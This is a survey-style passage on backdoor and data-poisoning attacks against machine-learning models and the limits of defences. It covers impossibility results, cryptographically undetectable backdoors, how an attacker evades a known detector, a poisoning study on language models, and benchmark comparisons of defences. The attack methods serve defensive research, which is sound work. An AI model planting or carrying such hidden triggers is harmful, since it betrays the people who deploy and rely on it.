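In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that no method that examines only the data can tell a poisoned dataset from an identical one that arose naturally. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, and models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. But a dataset with many cats in hats could also come from photographers who dress up their cats.

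An attacker may not even need to alter the data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to answer "deer". They conclude that every defence against backdoors must assume something about the clean data or the attack, whether or not its designers say so:

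| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons form a separate group in feature space | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Attacks designed to keep the groups together |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | Large, natural-looking triggers such as the hat |
| Poisons do not help the model classify clean data | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Some clean-label attacks |
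| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) | Data in which rare examples matter |

Their argument applies less directly to attacks that make faint pixel changes. Ordinary photographs don't contain gradient-matching perturbations, and purifiers exploit this difference. But purifiers too rely on an assumption, which is that the poison doesn't look like part of a natural picture.

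Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a formal version of the objection. They give the detector more than any real defender has: the whole training set and an exact description of how clean data is distributed. The detector must decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the examples, and it must do so reliably for every possible kind of clean data and every attack that differs from it enough. If there are |X| possible examples, it needs a training set of at least roughly

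N ≈ √(β · |X| · log(1/(2α)))

where α is the permitted error rate and β is how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker uses only a secret selection of one in a thousand of them. No poisoned example looks unusual on its own, so the detector can identify the poisoning only when examples start to repeat sooner than they would in clean data. The number of examples this takes is about the square root of the size of the selection.

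With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for pictures the size of CIFAR-10's is 10^3697 training examples, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about ten. The CIFAR-10 figure is so large because the theorem covers every possible arrangement of pixels, including pure static, and real photographs are far more regular. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases. Their theorem rules out a detector that needs no assumptions, which would have to do much more than a detector for photographs.

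They also show how an attacker who knows the detector can evade it. In a toy problem with two classes, the detector measured every example along one fixed direction and tested whether the measurements looked normal. The attacker flipped labels and moved the examples so that these measurements kept the same distribution. With about half of the 150 examples poisoned, the classifier's boundary shifted but the test found nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

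### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for pictures with some feature when k training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

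s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A trigger should have little effect without poisons, so g(0) is low. A successful backdoor makes g high, so s must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger still, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and the defender would have good reason to worry about it too.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, in most tests on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and estimated how much each training picture affects the model's answer for each of the others. An algorithm then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another. They discarded the 10% that appeared in such groups most often and retrained the network on the rest. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the retrained network classified correctly in four of their eight tests (higher is better).

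| Attack and share of data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Clean-label without adversarial changes, 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

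Their method kept this figure above 83% in all eight tests and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL, an earlier method, did slightly better in six of the tests and lost less accuracy. The new method's advantage is consistency, since ISPL was less effective against the two attacks whose clean-label poisons carried no adversarial changes.

The assumption failed in one of the tests with 5% of the data poisoned. Half the dataset already contained so many poisons that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated poisons from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. They found the problem by comparing the estimates with the true list of poisons, which a real defender would not have.

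These tests used only backdoors and did not include an attacker who knew the method. Training 100,000 networks is also impractical for datasets much larger than CIFAR-10. If the data has not been attacked, the strongest feature is a natural one, so the defender would throw away useful pictures.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable even though they don't resemble natural features. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any loan approved.

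One construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can produce it. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. If certain small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't find any input on which it differs from the original without breaking the signature scheme. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

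Another construction hides the backdoor from a bank that has all the model's parameters and the training data. It works on simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that never change. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern and otherwise follows the agreed training procedure exactly. To tell them from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself, if it could also verify that the company used them.

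In both cases, whoever trains the model plants the backdoor. A poisoner who controls only some of the data can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers, so these results don't show that poisoning can be undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning is usually detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures find traces of it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on poisoners. Suppose an attacker's secret rule for which inputs count as triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If ordinary training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in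 this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models followed the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacked models and the defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

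The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, and obtaining those may be most of the defender's work. In one experiment, the defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, to generate likely triggers and then labelled them by observing the backdoored model's behaviour. When a trigger required three to eight phrases at once, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also excludes poisons whose content the attacker has optimised for the trigger, as in Narcissus, so it doesn't cover many of the clean-label attacks that are hardest to filter.

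*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study how to detect a trigger when someone uses it, rather than find it in advance. The attacker must change a model's answer on a randomly chosen trigger while changing it on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and must say which. With unlimited computing, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. With realistic computing, there are cases that no defender can win, under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the model's program. The favourable result doesn't carry over directly to triggerless poisoning, because the game requires an attack that works for a random trigger, while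 in triggerless poisoning the attacker chooses the target.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detecting backdoors may be impossible, but a defender can still try to make them harmless without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

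They start from a trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, perhaps including 20 + 30. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 17, and runs the program on 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, which gives 37 and 13. The user then runs it on 37 + 13, which gives 50. The program never receives the original question. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time if the errors are independent, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

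The same idea can work on a model if the correct answers follow a simple rule. When they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender queries the model at random but related points and combines the answers. Each point looks like an ordinary input, so a model with good overall accuracy must answer most of them well. This works however the attacker corrupted the model, whether or not the target carries a trigger, and without access to the model's parameters. For another class of rules, including those that depend on only a few parts of the input, the defender can produce an entire clean model.

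Adding random noise to the input, as in randomised smoothing, is a simpler way to avoid one corrupted answer, but it doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the answers for every input near the target, which hardly affects overall accuracy. The new method spreads its queries across all ordinary inputs, where the attacker can't corrupt many answers without being noticed. Its weakness is its assumption about the correct answers, since nobody knows a simple formula that turns the pixels of a photograph into "frog" or "aeroplane". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help real systems.

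### How to test whether a defence is general

Every defence relies on some assumption, so its tests should include attacks that violate that assumption. To claim that a learned detector works on unknown attacks, researchers need to keep whole types of attack out of its training data, for example by training it on backdoors and testing it on triggerless poisons, then doing the reverse. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects altered inputs to finished models, is a useful precedent. Its detector did well on each attack in a mixture, but the paper does not call this "attack-agnostic" because the detector had been trained on all of them. In a separate test, the detector was trained on attacks by someone with full access to the model and tested on attacks by someone without that access, then the two were swapped.

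The attacker in such a test should also know the defence and have as much time to study it as its designers did. Evaluators should report results for the most exposed targets separately, along with how much clean data the defence removes and the effect of removing the same amount at random. It takes about 300 trials without a successful attack to show that the true success rate is probably below 1%.

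In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Around 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. They then tested 15 defences against five backdoors on three datasets and four network designs, in over 3,000 experiments. The table gives averages for some of the defences on CIFAR-100 when attackers poisoned 1% of the data.

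| Defence | When it acts | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 73.9% | 82.1% |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 64.8% |
| NAD | After training | 33.2% | 64.5% |
| I-BAU | After training | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| Meta-Sift | Before training | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 18.1% | 55.2% |

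None of these combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy, and the rankings changed with the data. On handwritten digits, PDB kept about 99% accuracy and held backdoor success below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. NAD and I-BAU reduced ImageNet accuracy to almost nothing. Meta-Sift, which had ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with backdoor success of at most 1% and accuracy of 66 to 80%. The difficulty of the dataset alone can't explain why Meta-Sift did better there. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they are. However, a defender facing an unknown attack would have little basis for choosing better settings.

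Results also depended on the type of trigger and network. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less, but Narcissus still worked against most defences that preserved accuracy. With Trap and Replace, backdoors succeeded about 7% of the time on one network design and 51% on another. Defences that did well against subtle attacks could still fail against crude ones. BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoors, worked 93.8% of the time against a filter called compatibility clustering. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

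Detectors can also fail when attackers poison less of the data than in the original tests. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) retested two detectors of backdoored models whose reported accuracy was 95% and 100% when attackers poisoned 5% of the data. At 0.1%, the detectors' accuracy was 54% and 72%.

Both comparisons cover only backdoors. They show how well defences work on new triggers, datasets and networks, but not whether a defence built for backdoors would stop a triggerless attack.
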